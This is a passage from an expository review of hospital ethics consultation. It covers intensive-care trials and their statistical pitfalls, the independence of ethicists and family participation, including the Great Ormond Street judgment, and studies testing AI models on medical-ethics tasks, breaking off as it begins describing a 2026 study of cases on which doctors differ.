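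The trials therefore show the effect of offering consultation, which is what a hospital manager needs to know. They show less clearly what a consultation does for a patient who has one. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, points out that many patients also crossed over in the 2003 trial, which makes it difficult to attribute the effects to consultation. However, crossover usually makes two groups more alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on whether there was one.

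Taiwanese patients receiving usual care had access to family meetings and a social worker, so the trial measured what an ethicist added to these. The ethicists were also unusually well qualified. All the consultants in the 2000 trial met ASBH's advanced standard, and those in Taiwan had doctorates and more than ten years of clinical training. A small American hospital whose committee handles one case a year can't assume it would get the same results.

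### The trouble with counting only patients who died

The main benefit in the American trials is fewer days in intensive care among patients who died in hospital. The researchers left survivors out of this comparison because they wanted to know whether consultation spares dying people treatment that cannot save them, and including survivors would have counted days of treatment that did save someone.

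But random assignment makes the two groups alike only at the start. A consultation often leads to a decision about life support, so it can affect who dies. The patients who died in one group may therefore differ from those who died in the other.

An invented example based on the death rates in the 2003 trial shows how this can mislead. Suppose that 58 of 100 patients under usual care die, after an average of eight days in intensive care. With consultation, the same 58 die after the same average stay, but the families of five patients who would otherwise have left hospital alive agree to stop treatment, and those five die after two days. The average stay among patients who died is now (58 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 63, or about 7.5 days. That is a third of the reduction in the 2003 trial, although the patients who would have died anyway spent just as long in intensive care.

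The data don't show that consultation caused extra deaths. The five extra deaths per hundred could be chance, and the 2000 trial found shorter stays with equal numbers of deaths. But comparing only patients who died cannot distinguish extra deaths caused by consultation from the outcome Schneiderman hoped for, in which the same people die after less time on machines.

The error can also make a good consultation look like a bad one. If a consultant persuades doctors to continue treatment for two more weeks, the patients who recover drop out of the comparison, and the longer treatment of those who die raises the average.

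*Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of reviews, gives a related result for several ways of supporting surrogates, including ethics consultation. It found that these may shorten intensive care by about two days among patients who die, but not among patients overall. Including survivors may have diluted a real effect, or the apparent effect may come partly from looking only at patients who died. Researchers could avoid this doubt by comparing all patients as randomised and by reporting deaths and days in intensive care together.

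### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers have pooled much the same studies and reached different conclusions. In *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs*, Au, Couillard and colleagues (2018) pooled 16 studies and estimated that consultation shortened intensive care by 4.65 days on average, with a range from about half a day to nearly nine days. The odds of consensus were about four times as high with consultation, with a range from no effect to 16 times. Observational studies probably inflate such results, since hospitals choose which patients get a consultation. A later pooled estimate in the review of reviews is a reduction of 1.2 days, closer to the result of the large 2003 trial.

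The Cochrane reviewers did not pool lengths of stay because the trials had measured them in different ways. They did pool deaths, and found a relative risk of 1.10, with a range from 0.99 to 1.23. If 46 of 100 patients would die under usual care, that means four or five more deaths per hundred with consultation, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about ten. The reviewers note that a real increase would not be surprising, because doctors and families often request a consultation to discuss stopping treatment, and some patients want to die without intensive care. Extra deaths alone would therefore not show that consultation caused harm, but they would still matter because some of those patients might have wanted to continue treatment.

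They also pooled costs and found no difference. That result is doubtful, because the margins of error they give for the 2003 trial's costs are far too wide to be consistent with the statistically significant saving they report for the same trial.

The Cochrane reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as "very low", the lowest of four grades, for every outcome. Nobody could blind the staff, two trials did not fully report the outcomes they had measured, and two recruited too few patients. No trial directly measured any of the reviewers' four main outcomes: conflict over the decision, moral distress, patients' involvement and patients' quality of life. The reviewers' only indirect measure of conflict was Chen and colleagues' consensus figure.

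The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (2025) reviewed the same four trials and rated the evidence on deaths as moderate. Each rating seems defensible for some outcomes, because staff who know about a consultation are very unlikely to miscount deaths but could easily overstate whether everyone agreed.

Outside the trials, the evidence is mostly opinion. *Outcomes of clinical ethics support near the end of life* (Haltaufderheide, Nadolny and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine surveys and four qualitative studies. The survey results were positive overall, but many of the surveys had weak methods and little justification for their choice of outcomes. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) collected 48 studies and found that few used validated questionnaires. It calls for researchers to agree on a core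 set of outcomes so that future trials can be compared.

### A hospital where consultation is mandatory

The newest large study comes from a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, which since 2013 has required an ethics consultation whenever someone asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, followed 1,150 patients through 2020. Among those with neurological illness, the average time on a ventilator fell from 22 days in the first two years to 15 in the last three. The time between consultation and withdrawal fell from 5.0 days to 2.6 for these patients and from 3.6 to 2.1 for the others.

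Every patient had a consultation, so the study has no comparison group. Intensive care may have improved over those years, doctors may have learned to raise the subject sooner, or the consultants may have become better at their work. The study also includes only patients for whom withdrawal was under discussion. It does show that a hospital can run more than 100 such consultations a year without their becoming slower, a reasonable worry about making them compulsory.

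### Whether shorter treatment is better treatment

Andereck and colleagues define nonbeneficial treatment as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had spent five days in intensive care and did not survive to leave hospital. Nobody at the bedside can know whether treatment meets this definition, because it depends on whether the patient survives. If two patients each have a 30 percent chance of recovery and each spend two weeks on a ventilator, the treatment counts as beneficial for the one who recovers and nonbeneficial for the one who dies, although the decision to treat was the same. The Cochrane reviewers add that some patients who die wanted the treatment they received.

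Mr Adler's case shows how badly the measure can fail. If the doctor had stopped the ventilator on day 15, on Daniel's word, Mr Adler would have counted as a patient who died after 15 days. If he dies at the end of the two-week trial the consultant proposed, he counts as one who died after 29 days. By this measure the consultation did harm, though only the consultation brought his treatment into line with his wishes.

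Schneiderman's defence starts from the kind of patient in his trials. In *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, a US government summary, he says consultation can turn attention from futile efforts to prolong life towards a comfortable and dignified death. Where families and staff are already in conflict, treatment may continue only because nobody has managed to talk about stopping, and few people would choose that for themselves. Defenders can also point out that days in hospital are easy to count and, unlike satisfaction scores, aren't affected by politeness. Since consultation did not clearly increase deaths, the shorter stays probably mean that patients who would have died anyway died sooner.

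This is a good reason to expect fewer unwanted days, but it does not show that the days in these trials were unwanted, because nobody compared them with what the patients had said. The extra time may also matter to relatives, even if a hospital that counted days would record it as a drawback. Nanavaty recalls a dying young woman's mother asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?" In Kaohsiung the team lets the family choose when withdrawal happens, so that relatives can come to say goodbye.

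### Other outcomes that researchers might measure

Money is the most contested alternative measure. Supporters argue that hospitals and society need to know what a service costs and saves. Critics cited by the Cochrane reviewers warn that consultation must never become a way to contain costs. Savings are worth reporting if they are a by-product of better decisions, but a hospital that judged its ethicists by savings would give them a reason to favour stopping treatment.

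Chen and colleagues chose agreement as a measure because it comes closer to what consultants are trying to achieve. But it also counts agreement on something the patient has refused. The rate also depends on whose agreement researchers record. In the 2003 trial, 81 percent of staff agreed with the decision reached, compared with 72 percent of relatives. Most people in both groups called the consultation helpful, though more than a quarter also found it stressful.

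In San Francisco, 75 percent of patients and relatives in the consultation group were satisfied with care, compared with 84 percent under usual care. Staff satisfaction was slightly higher with consultation. Both differences could be due to chance, but the Cochrane reviewers still wonder whether a hospital's own consultation service satisfies its staff better than its patients and their relatives.

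Relieving staff's moral distress is a common reason for having an ethics service, but no trial has measured this effect. A table in *Clinical ethics consultations* includes one survey in which 28 of 35 respondents felt that involving the service had reduced their distress at least somewhat. Like participants' reports on moral case deliberation, the survey provides decent evidence about staff but very little about patients.

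The outcome that matters most is whether the decision was a good one. Ellen Fox and colleagues listed "ethicality" among the four things evaluators should measure, but Chen and colleagues note that nobody has produced an instrument for it. The Cochrane reviewers suggest checking whether patients' end-of-life care matched their documented wishes, as researchers have done in studies of advance care planning. That would be an improvement, but it works only for patients who left evidence of their wishes. In Kaohsiung, 50 of the 1,150 patients had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed wishes about the end of life.

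Researchers could also measure how people made the decision, and Au and colleagues propose a list of such measures. A trial could count how often staff identified the authorised surrogate, asked the surrogate what the patient would have wanted, and told the family that a consultation was under way. These steps are easier to observe than whether a decision was ethical, and most people who disagree about when to stop treatment could still accept them as signs of a decent process. The count should draw on the hospital record and the family's account, not only the consultant's own note.

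### What the evidence supports

A hospital has reasonable grounds to offer consultation when staff have noticed a conflict. Consultation probably helps people reach a decision sooner, and most of those involved find it useful. The size of the effect is uncertain, and a small risk of extra deaths has not been ruled out. The evidence does not support sending an ethicist to every patient after a fixed number of days, or promising administrators that consultation will save money.

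The Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests proactive consultation with palliative care or ethics services for patients who may no longer benefit from intensive care. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, which seems about right. These patients are a narrower group than those in the San Francisco trial, and the trial evidence is stronger for palliative care specialists than for ethics consultation.

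No trial has tested whether consultation makes patients more likely to receive the care they would have chosen. In *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent*, Fox argues that a service can show its value without rigorous outcome studies, for instance by measuring how often it meets professional standards. This is convincing for the parts of a consultation that people are owed whatever the outcome, such as notice and a chance to speak. A hospital that claims more, for example that its ethicists spare patients unwanted treatment, needs a trial that records what the patients wanted.

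## Whom the ethicist works for: independence, bias and patient participation

The consultant who phoned Ruth works for the hospital whose staff had overlooked Ruth for 15 days. If the consultant writes in the record that nobody found the form naming Ruth, she embarrasses her colleagues. If she supports a longer trial of treatment than the doctor wanted, the hospital may lose money on the extra days, and the doctor may not call her again. Under *Ethics Consultations* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code, physicians who give ethics advice should balance everyone's concerns but focus on protecting the patient's needs and values. But the patient doesn't hire the consultant and usually doesn't ask for the consultation.

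### Jobs, budgets and superiors

A hospital can limit its consultant's advice through the terms of the job. Moreno once interviewed for a post in a Catholic health system that would have expected him to follow its position on abortion. Another hospital, founded by Orthodox Jews, made it clear that he should stay out of end-of-life questions. He knew about both limits beforehand, but a conflict that nobody foresaw would be harder. He imagines a hospital administrator willing to let immigration agents into the emergency room, an ethicist who objects, and a board that hesitates to overrule the administrator. The ethicist could go public, which Moreno calls admirable and "perhaps career-ending". She may also have a good salary to lose. In *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (2024), a survey of American clinical ethicists, full-time pay averaged about $188,000 among respondents with a clinical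 doctorate.

Moreno sees a good argument for giving all clinical ethicists some form of tenure, the job security that senior professors have. Tenure would protect consultants' jobs but not their budgets. In Fox and colleagues' second survey, only 56.5 percent of respondents thought their hospital funded ethics consultation sufficiently, down from 83 percent in the first. In hospitals with 500 or more beds, the figure was 32 percent. Consultants who need more money have to ask the managers whose decisions they may criticise, and Moreno doubts that hospitals have much reason to pay people who might create ethical problems as well as solve them.

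Most consultants also depend on the hospital for their main job, to which ethics is a sideline. Fox and colleagues asked the person most active in ethics consultation at each hospital for their main role, and the answer mentioned ethics in only 24 percent of hospitals. In its code of ethics, ASBH distinguishes a conflict of interest, in which a consultant might fear for her job if she disagrees with someone powerful, from a conflict of obligation, in which another duty pulls against the consultation. The director of an intensive care unit, for example, may be under pressure to shorten patients' stays. If she also advises on whether to continue Mr Adler's treatment, she has a reason unrelated to him to prefer a short trial of treatment.

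ASBH's three main remedies are to avoid the conflict, withdraw from the case, or disclose the conflict. A large service can assign cases so that the director never advises on her own unit. A small hospital may have nobody to replace her, so she can only disclose the conflict. Some consultants tell families at the start that the hospital pays them, and ASBH also wants consultants to be open about whom they report to and who funds their work. Disclosure lets Ruth give the advice less weight, but it doesn't provide her with another adviser.

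Relias Media's trade article *Ethicists' recommendations aren't always accepted*, however, suggests telling patients that the consultant is an "impartial third party". That is fair enough when Ruth disagrees with Daniel. But if she disagrees with the doctor, the consultant and the doctor have the same employer, and Ruth would have reason to feel misled if she found out later.

Whom the consultant reports to can also affect her independence. Annas and Grodin think ethics committees should leave risk management, the work of protecting a hospital from lawsuits and losses, to the legal team. A consultant who reported to the head of risk management would have to justify to that person any advice to tell a family about a harmful error.

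### Who asks, and what they ask

Staff also influence the service by choosing most of its cases. At Western Michigan University's medical school, patients and relatives request five or ten of about 250 consultations a year, according to Relias Media's *Patients Can Request Ethics Consults, But Almost None Do*. They never request one in 56 percent of the hospitals in Fox's second survey, though every hospital surveyed allows it.

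Many families do not know that ethics consultation exists, and those who do may not get through. Jennifer Walter, a physician at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and her colleagues studied how easily parents could contact an ethicist at 190 children's hospitals. *Parents Struggle to Contact Ethics Consultants* (2022) describes repeated calls, long waits and unreturned calls. Staff may hesitate to ask for a consultation because they fear retaliation. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2007) surveyed nurses and social workers in four US states after reports of such fears. A rule against vetoes does little for a nurse whose supervisor writes her next appraisal, so a hospital that wants staff to request consultations has to protect those who do.

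Patients and clinicians want different things from a consultation. In Basel, where staff initiate most of the ethics meetings, clinicians generally want to reconsider or improve a treatment plan, according to *Reflecting on the Reasons Pros and Cons Coercive Measures for Patients*. Patients and relatives want someone to hear their wishes, advise them on their options and help the clinicians understand them. *Shall parent / patient wishes be fulfilled in any case?* covers 32 consultations, from fertility treatment to newborn care, that clinicians requested because they found a patient's or parent's wish ethically problematic. A service that received only requests like these would seldom consider whether staff had offered a family too little. ASBH's draft standards also let hospital administrators request a consultation.

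Once a case is open, staff take part more than families do. Fox and colleagues asked about this in both surveys.

| Share of services that | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Must notify the attending physician beforehand | 76% | 55.1% |
| Must notify the patient or surrogate beforehand | 59% | 25.3% |
| Often or always talk one-on-one with clinical staff | 92% | 91.2% |
| Often or always talk one-on-one with the patient or family | 78% | 70.0% |
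| Often or always see the patient | 54% | 63.1% |
| Often or always hold a group meeting that includes clinical staff | 67% | 67.2% |
| Often or always hold a group meeting that includes family | 48% | 45.7% |
| Often or always hold a group meeting that includes the patient | 29% | 30.5% |

Some of the gap has acceptable explanations. Many patients are unconscious, some have no relatives, and a service may notify families even if no rule requires it. But ASBH expects consultants to notify the patient or surrogate, and three in ten services do not regularly speak with either. On average, services also recommended a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases. Some families have probably received a recommendation about a case they had no part in describing.

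### Shared outlook and outside members

A consultant with a secure job and an independent superior may still see a case much as the doctors do, because she trained with them or works beside them. The usual defence against this is to add people from outside. In Fox's second survey, lay people made up 4.1 percent of the people who did consultations. The average service had about nine people, which works out to roughly one lay person for every three services. Committees may have more lay members than consultation services, but most cases never reach the full committee.

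A lay member can ask what "poor outlook" means when the professionals have stopped noticing the phrase. She is less likely to change the result if she is the only lay member, the hospital chose her, and everyone else understands the medical evidence. At little cost, a hospital could appoint two lay members, who would find it easier than one to disagree with the professionals, and let a patients' organisation choose them.

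The best evidence that a shared outlook affects results comes from *Reinforcing medical authority* (Hauschildt and De Vries, 2020), a study of consultation records from 2011 to mid-2015 at a large US hospital that takes referrals for specialised care. Most cases were disagreements about treatment between clinicians and patients or surrogates, rather than novel moral dilemmas. The consultants usually proposed ways to improve communication. When the disagreement persisted, they most often based their solution on technical clinical judgement, which Hauschildt and De Vries interpret as reinforcing physicians' authority.

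That result does not prove bias. Some disputes depend on whether a treatment can work, and a fair consultant who applied ASBH's rule on inappropriate treatment would often side with the doctor. The concern is that a clinical term can conceal a judgement about values, as "futile" sometimes does. To learn how often that happens, researchers would need to examine the reasons recorded for each clinical judgement and ask families how they understood them. The study is also limited to one hospital and relies on records written by consultants.

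### The Great Ormond Street judgment

In 2020 an English judge criticised an ethics committee for leaving out a patient's family. The case concerned X, a nine-year-old girl with severe brain injury, chronic lung disease and a failing transplanted kidney. She was in intensive care at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. On 15 May the hospital's ethics committee agreed that further invasive treatment was not in her interests and that care should focus on her comfort. Her parents did not take part, and the committee did not have their views. Staff told them the outcome later that day. Two weeks later the hospital applied to the court for permission to withhold treatment.

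In the High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust v MX* (2020), Ms Justice Russell wrote that leaving patients and their families out of ethics committee discussions altogether "cannot be good practice and should generally be unacceptable". She called their lack of involvement an issue of medical ethics in itself, and was "most surprised" to learn that no guidance required them to be involved. The child's lawyer had shown her a statement from the UK Clinical Ethics Network that most British committees do not usually include patients or families. In her view, telling the parents afterwards did not repair the fault and added to their anxiety and sense of exclusion.

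She did not insist that families sit through the whole meeting, accepting that professionals need to speak frankly among themselves, without the gentler language they use with relatives. She thought that even at an urgent meeting, the committee could consider a letter or written notes from the family. She also wanted a clear protocol for telling families about the meeting and its outcome. In a reply printed in The BMJ (2020), the hospital said that it always tries to involve families, that the meeting had been urgent, and that the parents should have been invited.

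The committee only advised, so the due-process arguments against it are weaker than those against Texas committees, which can settle a patient's treatment. But an advisory committee needs the facts as much as a binding one does, and the judge held that the best evidence about X's quality of life came from her parents. Her father testified, for example, that X had received high-flow oxygen through the nose several times and that nobody had ever told him it distressed her. Whether to offer this oxygen again became one of the last two points in dispute, and X's court-appointed guardian disagreed with the hospital on both.

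Participation may also have helped the two sides agree. The parents could voice their concerns at two mediation meetings in June. The meetings ended without agreement, but the judge thought they had prepared the parents to hear the independent medical evidence. By 1 July the parents no longer opposed most of the limits on treatment. Their own expert supported many of those limits, so attending the May meeting might not have kept the case out of court.

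### Cover for the hospital

The suspicion that committees serve the institution is old. Annas (1991) summed it up in the title *Ethics Committees: From Ethical Comfort to Ethical Cover*. His later article with Grodin describes how committees can provide such cover without any legal immunity, because the chance of a successful lawsuit "approaches zero" if an expert committee agrees that a plan is good clinical practice. A doctor who rejects the committee's advice is legally exposed if the patient then does badly, so some doctors feel they can hardly refuse it, and some avoid asking for it.

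This weakens the objection that advice harms nobody. If the doctor is afraid to depart from a plan, it is nearly settled by the time the family hears of it, even though the family may still object.

Cover for the doctor can also serve the patient, since a doctor who feels protected may find it easier to stop treatment that the patient has refused. *Clinical ethics committees in nursing homes*, which describes one consultation about a patient with reduced capacity, lists among the committee's benefits that it gives the person responsible for the decision outside validation and shares that responsibility. Whether this is support or cover depends largely on whether the committee was willing to disagree. A service could show this by recording what the requester wanted at the start and publishing how often its advice differed. A low rate of disagreement would not prove that the service simply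 approved what requesters wanted, but a rate close to zero over several years would need explaining.

### Closeness to the wards

The main argument against distance is that clinicians ignore advisers they do not know. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* reports that Schupmann interviewed 31 clinical ethicists in 2021 about how they gained authority. Some received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to them. Others had few requests and little institutional support, and struggled to get anyone to follow their recommendations. At some hospitals, physicians tended to follow risk managers instead. Staff interviewed for *The VALUE Study*, at the Gemelli hospital in Italy, often described their ethics consultant as a mediator, including between teams and families.

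An ethicist's closeness to hospital staff probably makes the advice more usable, though the evidence comes from ethicists and staff. Ethicists may credit their relationships for influence that comes from a supportive chief executive, and nobody in these studies asked families whether the familiar consultant seemed to be on their side. Closeness also helps with facts known on the ward, because a nurse is more likely to confide in someone she knows. It helps less with facts that only the family has, as in the Adler case, where the consultant needed an afternoon on the phone more than a long friendship with the intensive care doctor.

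An ethics consultant can be both familiar to a hospital and independent of it by working on its wards every week for a different employer. Baylor College of Medicine employs five professors who also serve as ethics consultants at Houston Methodist Hospital, according to Relias Media's *Difficult cases unclear boundaries put ethicists at risk for burnout*. In Basel, a general hospital and a psychiatric hospital, each autonomous, share one ethics department that works with two advisory boards. A hospital manager cannot simply dismiss a consultant in such an arrangement, but could probably ask for a different one or end the agreement.

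Working for a hospital system protects an ethicist's independence less than it seems to. In a survey of ethicists in Catholic health care, published in Health Care Ethics USA, 52 percent worked for a regional system and about 21 percent for a national one. These ethicists may be freer to contradict a local manager, but their employer still bears the cost of the patient's care and any damage to the hospital's reputation.

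Hospitals with no common owner could set up a regional committee instead. Its members would judge other hospitals' staff as well as their own colleagues, and they would get more practice because the committee would see more cases. They might still go easy on each other's hospitals in the hope of the same treatment. Including lay members from outside the hospitals would reduce that risk, as would having members leave the room when their own hospital's case comes up. Whoever employs the consultants, staff will keep choosing most of their cases until patients and relatives know they can call and someone answers their calls.

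## How AI systems have done on the ethicist's tasks

People who cannot reach an ethics consultant can ask a chatbot at any hour. Researchers have tested the quality of chatbots' answers, mostly by giving AI systems short written cases and comparing their responses with the judgement of doctors or ethicists. These tests cover the reasoning and writing in a consultation much better than they cover fact-finding or handling disputes.

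### METHAD and the first test of GPT-4

In 2022 Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented METHAD, a program that recommends for or against a medical treatment on ethical grounds. They built it on Beauchamp and Childress's principles because, they write, these are easy to turn into numbers. The user enters about 20 facts, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, whether he has decision-making capacity, and how well his surrogate knows his wishes. The team left out the principle of justice because countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly.

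METHAD is a network of nodes joined by weighted links, and each node stands for a fact or a principle. The autonomy node multiplies the value of each fact that affects it by the weight of its link, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In an invented example, full capacity counts as 1 with a weight of 0.8, and being an adult counts as 1 with a weight of 0.5. The sum is 1.3, and a common conversion formula, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns it into 0.79. The node passes this number on to the nodes it affects, and the process repeats until the numbers stop changing. The last node then holds the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). If a patient with capacity refuses a life-saving treatment, the recommendation rises at first because the medical benefit is large, then falls once the refusal takes effect, and ends up against treatment.

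The team collected 69 cases from the literature, with the answers that ethicists had given, and set the weights using a search method modelled on evolution. The method starts from random sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and alters them over many rounds. METHAD's answers matched the ethicists' on 92 percent of the cases used to set its weights and on 75 percent of the cases it had not seen, where random guessing would match half.

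METHAD is used only after somebody has established the facts. Mr Adler's doctor would probably have entered that the son knew his father's wishes well, and the program could not have prompted the doctor to find out whether Mr Adler also had a daughter.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have since surpassed METHAD. They learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, so a user can describe a case in ordinary words and receive options and reasons instead of one number. Meier and colleagues had suggested that programs like theirs might give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too small for a committee, and chatbots can now do this. METHAD has the advantage that its designers could look up how much weight it gave each fact, which nobody can read directly from a language model.

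The early discussion was almost entirely theoretical. Only one of the 44 publications reviewed in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* drew on empirical research. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, then asked six ethicists to rate GPT-4's answers to eight complex cases. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5. Technical clarity scored highest, at 4.7, while depth and acceptability scored lowest, at 3.8 each. The ethicists thought GPT-4 identified the main issues but missed nuances and misapplied some principles. Their ratings also differed a good deal, with an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

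OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since then. Later researchers have also mostly compared a model's choices with a panel's, which makes it harder for a model to score well through clear writing alone.

### Writing the consultation note

Writing a consultant's note is a natural task for a language model because the note is all text. In one small experiment, researchers removed identifying details from real consultation notes from an academic medical center. They gave ChatGPT one, two or five of these notes as examples and had it write the ethical analysis and recommendations for a new case. They then repeated this with only the analysis and recommendations from the example notes. Two raters scored the results with the ECQAT, on which a record needs at least 3 out of 4 to pass.

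| ChatGPT learned from | One note | Two notes | Five notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Analysis and recommendations only | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only one of the six attempts passed. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT needs human oversight and that longer, more complex examples made its performance worse. But the scores do not support much of a pattern, because they all concern one case, and in the VA's work on the ECQAT, two raters often gave the same record different scores.

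The experiment covers only the last stage of a consultation, in which the consultant turns facts into an argument. Someone else had already gathered the facts. A newer model would probably write a better note from them.

### Questions with an agreed answer

Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister who teaches clinicians in trouble with their regulator, has given chatbots the tests he uses in his courses. In his honesty test, test-takers pick the best and worst response to each of 22 situations. Six professors of medical ethics, all doctors, set the answers. *Meet your new medical ethicist* (Sokol, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43 out of 44 in May 2025. The median was 41 among 139 medical students and 40 among 19 medico-legal advisers and paralegals. The model's one mistake was to treat a mandatory requirement as optional.

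In January 2026 Sokol tested AI models on 11 situations about professional boundaries, such as inappropriate comments to colleagues and sexual relationships with patients. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22 out of 22. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21, losing a mark for an option that unfairly criticised a patient (Sokol, *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*).

These are good scores, but Sokol drops any situation on which his professors disagree. In one that he dropped, a doctor has told a relative that he is treating a celebrity. All four professors agreed that the best response was to reveal nothing more, but they chose three different responses as the worst. The remaining situations test whether an adviser knows the norms that the profession regards as settled, much as the HEC-C exam does. A consultant needs that knowledge to rule out unacceptable options. But the medical students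 also came close to full marks, so the test can identify a poor adviser more easily than an excellent one.

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic got much worse results from older models. They wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, on topics such as consent, confidentiality and refusing treatment, and compared three models' answers with the majority answer of five doctors. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors on 27 cases, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 on 26, and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 22, or half.

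In one of the cases, a teacher brings in Rachel, a nine-year-old who has broken her elbow at school and needs non-urgent surgery. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. It did not address who has the right to decide, which a consultant would ask early on.

The researchers then revised the prompts they gave the models, adding examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and rewording questions until they could not reduce the disagreements further. By the end, each model agreed with the doctors on 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. In Rachel's case, the new question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no.

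This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases they used to measure the results. The reworded question about Rachel also points to the issue that the first answer missed. ChatGPT reworded it, but at a researcher's request. Fox and colleagues say that framing the question is possibly the hardest part of a consultation, and a worried relative using a chatbot may well frame it as badly as the first version did.

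The doctors, specialists in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models agreed with one another almost as closely, at 0.73, but their kappas with the doctors' majority answer were only 0 to 0.32. The models mostly differed from the doctors in the same direction, so asking a second chatbot would have given a user false reassurance. The doctors' majority answer could also be wrong.

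One ethicist's opinion is an even less reliable standard. *Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes how five older models compared with the ethicist Kenneth Goodman on three cases. In one, the decision is whether to withdraw treatment from a patient who lacks capacity and has not named a surrogate. The models suggested leaving the decision to the ethics committee or the doctors. Goodman objected that only a surrogate may decide, and that hospitals usually have to look for one among relatives and friends. He is right if the patient has a relative who can speak for him. If the patient has nobody, the models' suggestion of the committee matches ASBH's draft standards. The best answer would have been to find out first whether he had anyone.

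### Knowing the local rules and citing them

The limits on a patient's choices vary between countries, so a model that has learned mostly from American texts might give bad advice to someone elsewhere. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues tested eight models on Chinese rules about assisted reproduction. A language model wrote 986 questions from 168 articles of law and regulation, and two ethicists checked them. Of these, 906 were open-ended questions from the point of view of people such as patients, donors or clinic staff. Between July and September 2025, the team classed an answer as risky if it broke the rules, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning. The other answers earned marks for qualities such as citing a rule or principle and expressing some sympathy.

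| Model | Risky answers | Answers that cited a rule or principle | Answers that expressed sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 3.75% | 81% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.75% | 17% | 14% |
| Jingyiqianxun, a medical model | 6.07% | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.00% | 1% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller version | 29.91% | 9% | 6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that every model was poor at citing sources, but DeepSeek-R1 cited them in four answers out of five. The other models seem to have omitted sources out of habit, since they could recite the regulations when asked directly. This is still a serious fault in an ethics adviser. If a couple hears only that a clinic is not allowed to do what they want, they won't know whether the obstacle is a law, the clinic's policy or the chatbot's opinion, or whom to challenge.

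The low risk figures are uncertain because a second model did the scoring and was wrong on about one answer in ten for each safety criterion. The difference between 3.75 and 4.75 percent therefore means little, but the gap between the large and small versions of DeepSeek-R1 is too big for scoring errors to explain. Someone who runs a small free model on their own computer may get much worse advice than a leading model's scores suggest.

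### How far the models agree

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 new dilemmas with no reference answers. A third of the cases came from clinical practice, and the rest concerned medical technology, research and public health. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than the others. Each model answered yes or no to every case three times.

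Pairs of models gave the same answer 79 percent of the time on average. Because the models answered "no" more often than "yes", chance alone would produce about 53 percent agreement. Mitsuyama and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55, which means that agreement was a little over half of the way from chance to perfect: (79 − 53) / (100 − 53) = 0.55.

Llama-3-8B caused much of the disagreement. It answered yes in 17 percent of its runs, compared with 39 to 44 percent for the others. The five models were split on 27 of the 59 cases they all answered, and in 13 of those Llama-3-8B was the only model that differed. The four larger models therefore agreed on 45 of the 59 cases. In the other 14, nearly a quarter, a person could have received opposite advice from two leading models.

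Llama-3-8B was also one of the two most consistent models, giving the same answer on all three runs of every case. But a model can be consistent and still disagree with the others, so a user who gets the same answer twice has learned little about whether the advice is sound. The researchers also looked at seven cases on which every model had answered no, and in two of them the models' main justifications differed materially.

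The models split about as often on the cases that the researchers had rated easy (9 of 17) as on those rated hard (4 of 8). The numbers are small, but the ratings may partly explain the lack of difference. The three researchers who wrote and rated the cases were a radiologist, a medical AI specialist and a professor of AI in medicine, and none was a trained clinical ethicist.

Mitsuyama and colleagues claim only to have measured what the models recommend, not whether the recommendations were right. The task is a narrow part of consultation. The typical case was 18 words long, and a yes-or-no answer is the kind of verdict that ASBH tells consultants to avoid when several options are acceptable.

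### Cases on which good doctors differ

An adviser who knows the settled norms still faces questions they leave open. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, with some funding from OpenAI. They drafted 110 cases with the help of a language model, and doctors rejected 60. Each of the remaining 50 offers two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a psychiatric patient could be discharged or held in hospital against his will, which would protect him from harm but override his autonomy.

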